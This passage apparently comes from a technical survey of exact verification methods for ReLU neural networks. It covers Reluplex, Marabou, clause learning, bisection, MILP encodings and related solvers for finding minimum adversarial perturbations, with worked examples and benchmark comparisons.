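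| Pivot r₂ with a₂, reset r₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The answer is SAT with x = 0.5, and the solver never had to assume that either ReLU was active or inactive. (Katz and colleagues describe this network's output as always identical to its input. By their equations it is |x|, which is the same thing for the inputs in this query.)

Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. After the third row, Reluplex could have lowered z₁ to 0 instead of raising a₁. If it had done so by pivoting z₁ with y, y would have dropped back to 0, its starting value. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair. When the count reaches five, a number Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits the query into one part with a ≤ 0 and another with a ≥ 0. In each part the ReLU is linear and needs no more repairs. The number of ReLUs is finite, so the search always ends if the rules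 for choosing pivots are suitable. The answer is UNSAT only if every part ends in a contradiction.

### Settling ReLUs without a split

A solver can often determine a ReLU's state from the bounds on its input. If the lower bound is above 0, the ReLU is active for every network input within the given distance, and if the upper bound is below 0, it is inactive for all of them. Each ReLU fixed this way halves the number of remaining combinations of ReLU states.

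The tableau supplies the bounds. The largest possible value of a basic variable comes from putting in the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. The smallest value comes from doing the opposite. New bounds then lead to others. In the example network at radius 0.4, the chain runs like this:

- Since x lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so does a₁, while a₂ lies between −0.7 and 0.1. Therefore z₁ ≤ 0.5 and z₂ ≤ 0.1.
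- A score of 0 or less requires z₁ + 5z₂ ≥ 1. As 5z₂ is at most 0.5, z₁ must be at least 0.5.
- A positive z₁ means that the first ReLU is active, so x = z₁ ≥ 0.5.
- Then a₂ ≤ −0.7, so the second ReLU is inactive and z₂ = 0.
- This leaves s = 1 − z₁ ≥ 0.5, which contradicts s ≤ 0.

The solver returns UNSAT without splitting, whereas the plain Boolean search went through four cases. Similar reasoning gives the same answer for this network at every radius below 0.5. At 0.5, z₂ can reach 0.2 and the score can reach 0 with z₁ = 0, so the second step of the deduction no longer holds. It should fail at this radius, because x = −0.4 is now in the ball.

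Deeper networks are harder because bounds of this kind ignore that all the variables depend on the same input. Here z₁ reaches 0.5 only at x = 0.5, and z₂ reaches 0.1 only at x = −0.3. Combining the two limits gives a lowest score of 0, but the true lowest score in the ball is 0.5. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and eventually the bounds on many units include both positive and negative values. The solver then has to split on units, but each split narrows the bounds again. On the networks that Katz and colleagues tested, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

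Tightening bounds takes time, and ordinary simplex software does little of it, but Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile for ReLUs. Their program tightened bounds for one variable after each pivot and for the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots.

Tightening also exposes contradictions, when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. The solver must then undo a split, but the latest one may not have caused the contradiction. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth. Trying the alternatives to splits six, seven and eight would only produce the same contradiction. Conflict analysis traces the bounds back to the fifth split, and the solver returns there directly.

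### Tests on aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. The system had used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose its advice, and the networks were a possible replacement that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

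The first test compared Reluplex with four general-purpose SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. It used two of the networks and eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output could reach a certain value. All eight had solutions. Each solver had four hours.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
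| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' poor results on their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact fractions. Reluplex differs in both respects, since it supports ReLUs directly and uses floating-point numbers, which are much faster but subject to rounding error. The comparison therefore can't separate the two causes. Gurobi's results suggest that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. It also uses floating point, but according to its logs, it was quick on queries that needed no case splits and ran out of time on all those that did. The test is small, however, and because every query was satisfiable, it doesn't compare how well the solvers prove that no solution exists.

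Reluplex did produce such proofs in a second test, which checked properties the aircraft system should have. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and timed out on four. The proofs took about 110 hours in total and 1.5 million splits, or some 37,000 per network. The maximum number of splits in force at once averaged 47, out of a possible 300. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which a network's output differed from the original table, confirming a fault that simulations had already suggested.

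The third test asked the question at issue here, whether any input within a given L∞ distance changes the network's advice. Katz and colleagues picked five arbitrary inputs to one network and tried five radii. These are the results for three of them:

| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 s | UNSAT, 863 s | UNSAT, 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 s | UNSAT, 436 s | UNSAT, 4,344 s |
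| 0.05 | SAT, 24 s | UNSAT, 99 s | UNSAT, 1,331 s |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 s | UNSAT, 53 s | UNSAT, 221 s |
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 s | UNSAT, 1 s | UNSAT, 6 s |

For point 1, ε* is therefore greater than 0.025 and at most 0.05, while for points 3 and 5 it is greater than 0.1. The same network can thus be much less robust at one input than at another.

Proof time rises steeply with the radius. For point 5, it increases from six seconds to four hours as the radius grows tenfold. This is probably because more ReLUs can change state in a larger ball, so the bounds fix the states of fewer of them. A SAT answer can come much sooner because the search stops at the first adversarial input. Point 1 shows both effects. Its slowest query was the proof at radius 0.025, and the queries for the three larger balls, which contain adversarial inputs, took less time.

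These networks have only five inputs, compared with 784 for a small image, so the times don't carry over directly to image classifiers.

### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a complete rewrite of it. Strong and colleagues extended Marabou from answering queries to optimisation. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which still splits on ReLUs but by default no longer repairs them one pair at a time.

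The new procedure, DeepSoI, depends on relaxing each ReLU. If a ReLU's input a has a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, its graph bends at 0. The relaxation allows every point between that graph and the straight line joining its two ends. This region is a triangle, so linear inequalities can describe it.

DeepSoI searches among the points that satisfy all the relaxed constraints. It adds up how far each ReLU's output is from the correct value for its input, and tries to reduce this total, partly through random moves. When the total is 0, the values are those of an actual run of the network. If it stays above 0, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the greatest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure.

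Marabou 2.0 also has better bounds. It offers seven ways of computing them and runs one each time the search reaches a new state. The default method, DeepPoly/CROWN, uses linear functions as bounds in place of fixed numbers. The example network shows why that helps. At radius 0.4, the upper lines of the two triangles give

z₁ ≤ 0.625(x + 0.3) and z₂ ≤ 0.125(0.5 − x).

Substituting both bounds into s = 1 − z₁ − 5z₂ cancels the terms in x and leaves s ≥ 0.5, whereas the fixed limits on z₁ and z₂ gave only s ≥ 0. The solver therefore gets the true lowest score in the ball in one step. In larger networks the result usually isn't exact, but it is often tighter than the one from fixed limits because the bounds are written in terms of the same input.

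Marabou also speeds up splits by giving each ReLU an extra variable t = z − a, which can't be negative. The solver can then assume that the ReLU is active by adding the bound t ≤ 0, or inactive by adding z ≤ 0. Neither bound requires a new equation, so simplex doesn't have to rebuild its tableau. Wu and colleagues measured that this cut the running time of the simplex part by more than 50%.

The original Reluplex still appears in new work, such as the 2026 preprint *Conv-Reluplex*, which applies it to the last layers of image classifiers. The preprint offers little evidence about what the method can do today. Xu and colleagues give no running times, compare their tool with no other verifier, and cite no dated work later than 2018. Their main result is that training on adversarial examples for the digits 1, 3 and 6 raised accuracy on other such examples from 0% to 99.65%. The starting figure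 is 0% because the examples were inputs that the original network got wrong. The test examples also came from the same tool and the same three digits as the training examples. Xu and colleagues also ran Reluplex on one image of each digit before and after the training. At a feature radius of 0.6, the number of wrong classes Reluplex could reach fell from five to two for the 1, and from two to none for the 3 and the 6. These results are encouraging, but three images are too few to establish how much the training improved the network.

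### Learning from contradictions

A solver saves time once by returning directly to the split that caused a contradiction. It can save more by recording the contradiction as a new clause, so that it never tries the same combination of ReLU states again. This is called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and modern SAT and SMT solvers rely on it heavily. Duong and colleagues argue that Planet and Reluplex lost much of the benefit of CDCL by moving the ReLU cases out of the Boolean part of the solver.

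A good clause is shorter than the list of assumptions that led to the contradiction. Suppose that, at radius 0.4, a solver has assumed that the first ReLU is active and then that the second is inactive. The second assumption makes z₂ = 0. The solver already has the bound z₁ ≤ 0.5, so s ≥ 0.5, which is a contradiction. That bound holds whether or not the first ReLU is active, so the first assumption was irrelevant. The solver can therefore learn the clause "the second ReLU is active", which rules out both patterns in which it is inactive, including one that the solver hasn't tried. With the second ReLU active, x ≤ −0.2, so the first ReLU is inactive and s = 2 + 5x ≥ 0.5. This is also a contradiction, so the solver returns UNSAT.

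One way to find the assumptions that matter is to remove some and call the linear solver again to see whether the contradiction remains, but this is slow. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the proof of the contradiction instead. When linear constraints have no common solution, some of them can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to give a false statement, such as 0.5 ≤ 0. Constraints that aren't in the sum aren't needed for the contradiction. PICID traces each bound in the sum back to its origin, and the assumptions it reaches form the clause.

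Much of what a solver derives is unnecessary for the proof. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) traced dependencies in the same way to shorten UNSAT proofs while the solver was still building them. Their best method removed an average of 37% to 82% of the proof, depending on the benchmark.

NeuralSAT, the solver that Duong and colleagues built, combines clause learning with bounds made of linear functions. It also restarts from time to time, dropping its assumptions but keeping its clauses. They demonstrate it on a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLUs, whose output is supposed never to exceed 0:

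1. The initial bounds allow outputs up to 1, so NeuralSAT assumes that one of the ReLUs is inactive.
2. The output is now at most −1. This rules out a violation, and NeuralSAT learns that the ReLU must be active.
3. With that ReLU active, the other one's value is at least 0.5, so it must be active too.
4. With both states fixed, the linear solver finds no output above 0, and the answer is UNSAT.

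NeuralSAT made one assumption and derived everything else. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems it could verify in a difficult set by 53%. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT entered the 2026 verification competition with the same basic design.

DeepCDCL adds clause learning to Marabou. Liu and colleagues found that looking for short clauses could hold up the search, so they moved it to separate threads. In one query about an MNIST network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, Marabou explored 179 states before returning UNSAT, and DeepCDCL explored 17. Across their MNIST tests, though, DeepCDCL solved four more UNSAT queries than Marabou and six fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues explain that DeepCDCL tends to stay in one part of the search space until it has proved that part empty, while Marabou's threads spread out and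 are more likely to find an adversarial input. They had already removed the 97 queries that a gradient-based attack could solve, so the remaining SAT queries were probably harder than usual.

The results for PICID, which joins Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL, show a similar pattern on MNIST. Isac and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each of 180 ACAS Xu queries and 540 MNIST queries. The MNIST networks had 512 or 1,024 ReLUs, and each query concerned a single wrong class. The solvers answered this many queries:

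| Solver | ACAS Xu, SAT | ACAS Xu, UNSAT | MNIST, SAT | MNIST, UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 40 | 87 | 35 | 165 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 25 | 209 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 54 | 215 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | – | – |

On MNIST, PICID on its own solved 44 more UNSAT queries than Marabou but 10 fewer SAT queries. Clause learning can therefore help with proofs and still slow down the search for an adversarial input. On a set of language-processing networks, though, PICID found more SAT answers than Marabou. The version of Marabou in the table had to record proofs, which works with only some of its features, so the ordinary version might do better.

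NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, and its UNSAT answers took 76 seconds on average. Isac and colleagues attribute its lead to bounding methods that PICID omits because they are hard to record in a detailed proof. This suggests that strong bounds matter at least as much as clause learning. In preliminary tests, the general-purpose SMT solver CVC5, the successor to CVC4, still could not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

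Learned clauses can also remain valid in later queries. In the example network, the clause "the second ReLU is active" holds at radius 0.8, where z₁ is at most 0.9, so an inactive second ReLU would give s ≥ 0.1. The clause also holds at every smaller radius, because those balls lie inside this one. It doesn't hold at radius 0.9, because that ball contains the adversarial input x = 1, where the second ReLU is inactive.

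Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that clauses learned for a larger ball can always be reused for a smaller one in this way, and they added the technique to Marabou. They then tried to find ε* to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, which takes a series of queries at different radii for each image. Reusing clauses cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images completed from 160 to 185. The search still timed out on more than 800 images.

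## From yes-or-no answers to the smallest perturbation

A query at radius δ gives either an upper or a lower bound on ε*. To find ε*, one can repeat the query at different radii or have the solver minimise the distance.

### Bisection

Bisection keeps an interval that contains ε*. The lower end, δ_min, starts at 0, and the upper end, δ_max, starts at the distance of any known adversarial input. Carlini and colleagues ran this procedure with Reluplex:

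1. Query the midpoint of the interval.
2. If the answer is UNSAT, raise δ_min to the midpoint.
3. If the answer is SAT, lower δ_max to the distance of the input that the solver returned.
4. Stop when δ_max − δ_min is below a chosen tolerance.

The method works because a larger ball contains every smaller one. An adversarial input within distance 0.5 is also within distance 0.6, so as the radius grows, the answer changes only once, from UNSAT to SAT, at ε*. An UNSAT answer at 0.45 therefore also rules out all smaller radii.

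Suppose that an attack on the example network has found x = 1, at distance 0.9. If every SAT answer returns an input at the very edge of the ball, the search runs like this:

| Query | Radius | Answer | Interval that contains ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.45 | UNSAT | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.675 | SAT | 0.45 to 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | SAT | 0.45 to 0.5625 |
| 4 | 0.50625 | SAT | 0.45 to 0.50625 |
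| 5 | 0.478125 | UNSAT | 0.478125 to 0.50625 |

Each query at least halves the interval, so a search that starts at distance δ₀ needs about log₂(δ₀/tolerance) queries. Narrowing the interval from 0.9 to 0.001 takes ten queries. The interval never shrinks to a single point here, because 0.5 is never a midpoint. Strong and colleagues note that bisection always ends with floating-point bounds, which have limited precision, but may not end with real-number bounds.

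The search takes fewer queries when it starts from a closer adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues started from the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose L∞ distances on their ordinary MNIST network averaged 0.063. Reaching their tolerance of 0.001 from there takes six queries, compared with ten from the largest possible distance of 1. The attack's L1 distances averaged 7.551, which takes 13 queries, and Carlini and colleagues give this as another reason their L1 searches were slower.

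The difficulty of the queries matters more than their number. The hardest are usually those just below ε*, where the solver must prove that a ball contains no adversarial input even though one lies just outside it. Large balls can also take a long time to search. When Strong and colleagues implemented bisection within a fixed region, they started in the middle instead of first checking the whole region, hoping they would never have to search most of it.

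If a query times out, the interval from the earlier queries remains valid, and a query at a smaller radius may still succeed and raise δ_min. Carlini and colleagues reported the last δ_max whenever a search timed out. On the ordinary network, 38 of 90 L∞ searches finished, and only 6 of 90 L1 searches did. Their averages over all 90 searches are therefore upper bounds on the average minimum.

Extra machines can shorten the search by testing several radii at once. Three machines can test the radii at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the interval, which leaves a quarter of the interval after one round. For an untargeted minimum, the result for one wrong class also helps with the next. If a perturbation of size 0.03 makes the network misclassify a 3 as an 8, the first query for class 5 should use radius 0.03. An UNSAT answer then rules out class 5 without a full bisection.

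### Branch and bound inside the solver

Bisection starts a new search at every radius, and these searches repeat some of the same work. Elsaleh and colleagues avoided part of this repetition by reusing learned clauses. Strong and colleagues extended Marabou to minimise the distance in a single search, and call the result MarabouOpt.

Like Reluplex, MarabouOpt splits on ReLUs and solves a relaxation in each branch. The relaxation now has an objective, so it returns the smallest distance that the loosened constraints allow. The true minimum in the branch can't be smaller than this. There are three possible outcomes:

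- If the relaxation's distance is no better than that of the best adversarial input so far, the solver discards the branch.
- If the relaxation's solution also satisfies every ReLU equation, it is a real adversarial input and the closest one in the branch. The solver records it as the new best.
- Otherwise, the solver splits on another ReLU.

After finding an adversarial input, the solver keeps searching for a smaller perturbation, whereas an ordinary query would end there. The input it found lets it discard more branches. The search always ends, because the relaxation is exact once every ReLU has a fixed state.

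Much depends on how closely the relaxation follows the ReLU. Suppose that a ReLU's input a lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. Such a ReLU is unstable, meaning that the bounds do not settle its state. Written out, the triangle relaxation that DeepSoI also uses is

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality is the triangle's upper line. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so halving both bounds reduces it to a quarter.

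On the example network, the attack's distance of 0.9 limits x to the range from −0.8 to 1. Then a₁ lies between −0.8 and 1, and a₂ between −1.2 and 0.6. The upper lines of the two triangles are

z₁ ≤ (x + 0.8)/1.8 and z₂ ≤ (1 − x)/3.

At the original input, x = 0.1, they allow z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.3, which would make the score 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The original input therefore counts as adversarial under the first relaxation, which returns a distance of 0, a valid but useless lower bound on ε*.

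The solver now splits on the second ReLU. In the active branch, x ≤ −0.2, so the first ReLU must be inactive. The score is 2 + 5x and the nearest solution is x = −0.4, at distance 0.5. All the ReLU equations hold there, so 0.5 becomes the best distance so far.

In the inactive branch, x ≥ −0.2 and z₂ = 0, so a score of 0 requires z₁ ≥ 1. With the new lower bound on x, the first triangle's upper line is z₁ ≤ (x + 0.2)/1.2, which reaches 1 only at x = 1. This point is at distance 0.9, so the solver discards the branch. By solving three linear programs, the solver has shown that ε* is exactly 0.5.

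The relaxation that Strong and colleagues describe for MarabouOpt lacks the upper line. It has only z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and fixed bounds on each variable. In the inactive branch it would allow z₁ = 1 at x = 0.1 and return a distance of 0, so the solver would have to split again:

| Branch | Distance with the upper line | Distance without it |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0 |
| Second ReLU active | 0.5 | 0.5 |
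| Second ReLU inactive | 0.9, discarded | 0, split again |
| Second inactive, first active | – | 0.9, discarded |
| Both inactive | – | infeasible |

A solver could also avoid the extra split by shrinking the ball each time it finds a closer adversarial input. Within distance 0.5, x is at most 0.6, so z₁ can't reach 1 and the branch is infeasible.

Branch and bound also gives an interval for the minimum perturbation size when time runs out. The upper end is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, and the lower end is the smallest relaxation value among the open branches. But a single open branch with a value of 0 keeps the lower end at 0, however many other branches the solver has finished. Bisection may give a better lower bound in the same time after completing only a few queries.

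### Optimisation modulo theories

General-purpose SMT solvers can also minimise an objective, a problem known as optimisation modulo theories (OMT). *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs* (Sebastiani and Tomasi, 2014) combines SMT search with standard minimisation methods inside the solver MathSAT. Sebastiani and Tomasi wrote that they knew of no earlier SMT solver that could minimise a cost over arithmetical variables.

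A simple combination alternates between the two. On the example network it could run as follows:

1. The SMT search finds an adversarial input with the first ReLU active. Simplex minimises the distance within that activation pattern and gets 0.9.
2. The solver adds the constraint that the distance be less than 0.9 and continues. It finds an adversarial input with the second ReLU active, and simplex reduces the distance to 0.5.
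3. The solver adds the constraint that the distance be less than 0.5. The answer is UNSAT, so ε* is exactly 0.5.

The loop needs no tolerance because its last step rules out every smaller distance. It must end because each pattern can supply a new best distance only once.

Z3 has an optimising component called νZ. Bjørner and Phan (2014), in *νZ*, describe how it extends SMT-LIB with the commands `minimize` and `maximize`. In the earlier SMT-LIB file, the following lines would replace the two distance assertions and the final command:

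```
(declare-const d Real)
(assert (>= d (- x 0.1)))
(assert (>= d (- 0.1 x)))
(minimize d)
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The variable d must be at least as large as the change to x, and minimising d makes the two equal. The solution is d = 1/2 and x = −2/5.

OptiMathSAT is a similar tool developed from MathSAT. In *Pushing the Envelope of Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear-Arithmetic Cost Functions*, Sebastiani and Trentin (2014) added support for integer variables, multiple objectives, and reusing work between related problems. All three could be useful for finding adversarial inputs. Integer variables can restrict each pixel to the 256 levels of an image file. With two objectives in order of priority, a solver could find the smallest L∞ distance and then the image at that distance with the smallest L1 distance. The nine targeted problems for one image share nearly all their constraints,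 so the solver could reuse work between them.

The obstacle to using OMT solvers is speed. Strong and colleagues observe that they use exact arithmetic, as SMT solvers do. Exact fractions tend to get longer as a solver combines them. For example, 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/11 is 131/231. Simplex repeatedly combines thousands of network weights, so its fractions can become very long, which slows each operation. A floating-point program avoids this by rounding every result to a fixed length.

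The evidence against OMT is indirect, because Strong and colleagues did not time an OMT solver. They rely on the test by Katz and colleagues, which can't separate the effect of exact arithmetic from the effect of having no direct support for ReLUs. However, an OMT solver has to prove that no closer adversarial input exists, which is at least as hard as the corresponding UNSAT query, so it is unlikely to succeed where its underlying SMT solver fails.

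### Mixed-integer linear programming

Operations researchers have long used MILP for problems that combine linear constraints with choices. General optimisation software solves these by branch and bound, so the user only has to write down the network and an objective. *OMLT*, a toolkit for embedding trained networks in optimisation problems, illustrates the advantage. *OMLT* (2022) notes that dedicated verifiers can't handle minimally distorted adversarial inputs, whereas a general optimisation model can. (They can't pose the problem directly, that is. Bisection gets round the restriction.)

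Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built the MILP verifier MIPVerify. For each unstable ReLU it adds a variable p that must be 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·p and z ≤ a − l(1 − p).

If p = 0, the neuron is inactive. The third inequality gives z ≤ 0, so z = 0. The second then requires a ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes z ≤ a − l, which holds anyway because a is at least l. If p = 1, the neuron is active. The fourth inequality gives z ≤ a, which together with the second means z = a. The first then requires a ≥ 0, and the third becomes z ≤ u, which also holds anyway.

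A ReLU needs no p if its bounds already determine its state. It is encoded as z = a if l ≥ 0, and as z = 0 if u ≤ 0.

The objective is the distance, which for L∞ is a single variable that must be at least as large as the change to any pixel. For L1, each pixel has its own variable, at least as large as the change to that pixel, and the objective is the sum of these variables. The L2 objective is a sum of squares, which linear SMT can't express, so it requires software for mixed-integer quadratic programming. None of the three norms adds any 0-or-1 variables.

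#### Why tight bounds matter

MILP software begins by allowing each p to take any value between 0 and 1. The upper limit on z is then the smaller of u·p and a − l(1 − p). The first of these rises with p and the second falls, so z can be largest where they are equal, at p = (a − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper line of the triangle. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, also prove this equivalence. The encoding thus brings the triangle relaxation with it, and the relaxation is only as tight as l and u.

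Some earlier MILP encodings replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|. For the second ReLU of the example network at radius 0.4, a₂ lies between −0.7 and 0.1, so M is 0.7. At the original input, a₂ is −0.3. The upper line for the true bounds allows z₂ up to 0.05 there, whereas the line for ±0.7 allows 0.2. Since the score contains −5z₂, a z₂ of 0.2 is enough to push the score below 0. The original input therefore counts as adversarial under the looser relaxation, and the solver has to split. With the true bounds, the lowest score is 0.5, as calculated earlier, and the solver doesn't need to split.

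MIPVerify can calculate bounds in two ways. Interval arithmetic, which combines fixed limits on each unit's inputs as Reluplex does, is fast but gives loose bounds in deeper layers. Linear programming is slower but gives tighter bounds because it takes all the earlier layers into account, with their ReLUs relaxed. MIPVerify uses interval arithmetic first, then linear programming only if it's still uncertain whether the ReLU is active or inactive. Once that is certain, tighter bounds can't improve the ReLU's encoding.

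Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each technique by removing it. The task was to settle queries at L∞ radius 0.1 for an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, and the search size in the table is the mean number of linear programs solved during the main search:

| Version | Mean time per image | Search size |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MIPVerify | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programming for all bounds | 7.8 s | 1.9 |
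| Bounds valid for all images, not just the ball | 58 s | 650 |
| −M and M in place of l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The third row excludes an hour of one-time preparation. In the last row, nearly all the time went into calculating bounds, a step that relies on the encoding of the earlier layers. With the complete method, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs remained unstable. However, the network was a favourable case because it had been trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst error in the ball.

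The results also depend on the MILP solver. On the same task, the commercial solver Gurobi averaged 3.5 seconds, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 19 and 36 seconds, respectively. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of the images.

#### The speed-up over Reluplex

Tjeng and colleagues also compared how long it took to find minimum targeted perturbations on small MNIST networks. For L∞, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, and all its searches finished. They took the Reluplex times from another team's publication, so different hardware might explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of a hundred or more. The comparison was also between a mature commercial optimiser and a research prototype, so it doesn't show that MILP is inherently that much better than SMT.

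### Moving outward through the linear regions

GeoCert, another exact method, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced in 2019, searches a network's linear regions in order of distance from x₀. It starts in the region that contains x₀ and keeps a list of that region's borders, sorted by distance. It repeatedly takes the nearest border from the list. If a new region lies behind that border, it adds the new region's borders to the list. The search stops when it reaches a border where the class changes.

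In the example network, the original input 0.1 lies in the region x > 0. That region has a border at x = 0, at distance 0.1, and a change of class at x = 1, at distance 0.9. GeoCert crosses the border at x = 0 first because it is nearer, and finds the next border at x = −0.2, at distance 0.3. It crosses that border too and finds a change of class at x = −0.4, at distance 0.5. This is now the nearest item on the list, so GeoCert returns ε* = 0.5 without processing x = 1.

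The distance to the last border crossed is always a lower bound on ε*, so stopping early still gives a useful result. But the search visits every region closer than the nearest adversarial input, and there can be a huge number of these when the network has hundreds of input dimensions.

Strong and colleagues describe a related method without the ordering. Some verifiers calculate all the regions in a given set of inputs and the outputs each region can produce. The method takes the part of each region that gives a wrong class, minimises the distance within it, and keeps the smallest result. Each minimisation is easy, but the number of regions can again grow exponentially.

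### The methods on the same queries

Strong and colleagues tested MarabouOpt, MIPVerify and MarabouBin, their name for a bisection that calls Marabou. Each query had one processor and two hours of computing time. MarabouBin stopped when its interval was narrower than 0.0001.

The MNIST queries used four networks with 100 to 800 ReLUs in 10 or 20 layers. Each query had a target class, and the search covered L∞ distances up to 0.05. The other minimum-perturbation queries used the 45 ACAS Xu networks and perturbed one of the five inputs at a time.

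| Method | MNIST, solved of 200 | Mean time | ACAS Xu, solved of 225 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 61 | 1,625 s | 138 | 2,178 s |
| MarabouBin | 29 | 1,838 s | 123 | 4,103 s |
| MarabouOpt | 14 | 944 s | 174 | 1,301 s |

Each method's mean time covers only the queries it solved, so the means aren't directly comparable. MarabouOpt's low MNIST mean, for instance, comes from just 14 queries, which may have been the easiest.

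MIPVerify solved the most MNIST queries, and MarabouOpt solved the most ACAS Xu queries. MarabouOpt spent about 900 seconds tightening bounds on many of the ACAS Xu queries, then completed the search quickly.

Strong and colleagues conclude that building the optimisation into the solver generally works better than bisection. That holds for ACAS Xu and for two further sets of queries, which fix the inputs' range and maximise an output. But on the MNIST minimum-perturbation queries, bisection solved twice as many as MarabouOpt, a result they call surprising and don't explain. The loose relaxation is a likely cause. Without the triangle's upper line, many branches probably return distances near 0, so MarabouOpt can't discard them. Bisection's first query used a radius of 0.025, and every SAT answer made the next ball smaller. Smaller balls give tighter bounds and fewer unstable ReLUs.

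An MNIST query counts as solved if the solver proves that no adversarial input exists within 0.05, although this shows only that the minimum for that target is greater than 0.05. The ACAS Xu results provide little evidence about perturbations that change all five inputs together, since the objective measured only one of them.

The minimum perturbations varied widely. On the smallest MNIST network, MarabouOpt found that a change of 0.001 per pixel was enough to get one image classified as a 1, while another image required a change of 0.048 per pixel to be classified as a 7.

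MIPVerify and MarabouOpt together solved over 99% of the queries that any of the three methods solved, so running both would have been better than choosing one. The ranking is dated because the tests predate Marabou's DeepPoly bounds, which could make a considerable difference to both of its versions.

### Letting an attack shrink the search

The bounds l and u depend on the size of the ball, which isn't known in advance when minimising the perturbation. Bounds that hold for every possible image are safe but very loose. If an attack finds an adversarial input at distance 0.04, the closest one can't be farther away, so the bounds only need to hold within that distance.

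Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, used this idea in a 2021 program called Agrify. It runs a gradient-based attack, calculates bounds for the ball whose radius is the attack's distance, and passes the MILP to Gurobi. The result is correct even if the attack finds only a distant adversarial input, but the bounds are looser and the search takes longer.

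According to the paper's abstract, Agrify is up to 69 times faster than other verifiers. Its largest reported speed-up over MIPVerify is about 36 times, on a robustly trained network with 500 ReLUs, where Agrify took 1,028 seconds for 98 images and MIPVerify took 36,495. On the other five networks, the speed-up was between about 3 and 7 times. The two verifiers also calculate their bounds differently, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the attack. The verifier Venus was faster than Agrify on three of the four MNIST networks, but it only answers queries at a fixed radius and doesn't look for the closest adversarial input.

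By default, Agrify minimises the distance to only one wrong class, the one with the second-highest score at the original input. That class is often but not always the nearest, so finding the untargeted ε* still requires a run for every wrong class. The starting ball must also suit the target class. If the attack reached a different class, its distance is not an upper bound on the minimum for the target class, and the bounds for that ball may exclude the smallest perturbation.

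### MILP work in 2025 and 2026

*FormuEvo* starts with a standard mixed-integer program for finding the minimum L1 perturbation, then uses a large language model to guide an evolutionary search for equivalent programs that the solver can handle faster.

Most of the other new work fixes the radius and optimises the score. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025), for example, maximises the difference between a wrong class's score and the right one's within an L1 ball. If the maximum is positive, the input that attains it is adversarial. A maximum of zero or less proves that the wrong class can't overtake the right one within the ball. This method doesn't return ε*, but bisection over the radius can use its answers to approximate it.

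The example network shows how *SART* reduces the number of 0-or-1 variables. To find the highest score in a ball, a solver maximises 1 − z₁ − 5z₂, which means making z₁ and z₂ as small as possible. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a stop each one exactly at the ReLU's output, so neither ReLU needs a 0-or-1 variable. To find the lowest score, the solver makes z₁ and z₂ as large as possible, so each unstable ReLU does need one. Computing both bounds therefore takes one variable per unstable ReLU in total, where the usual encoding takes two.

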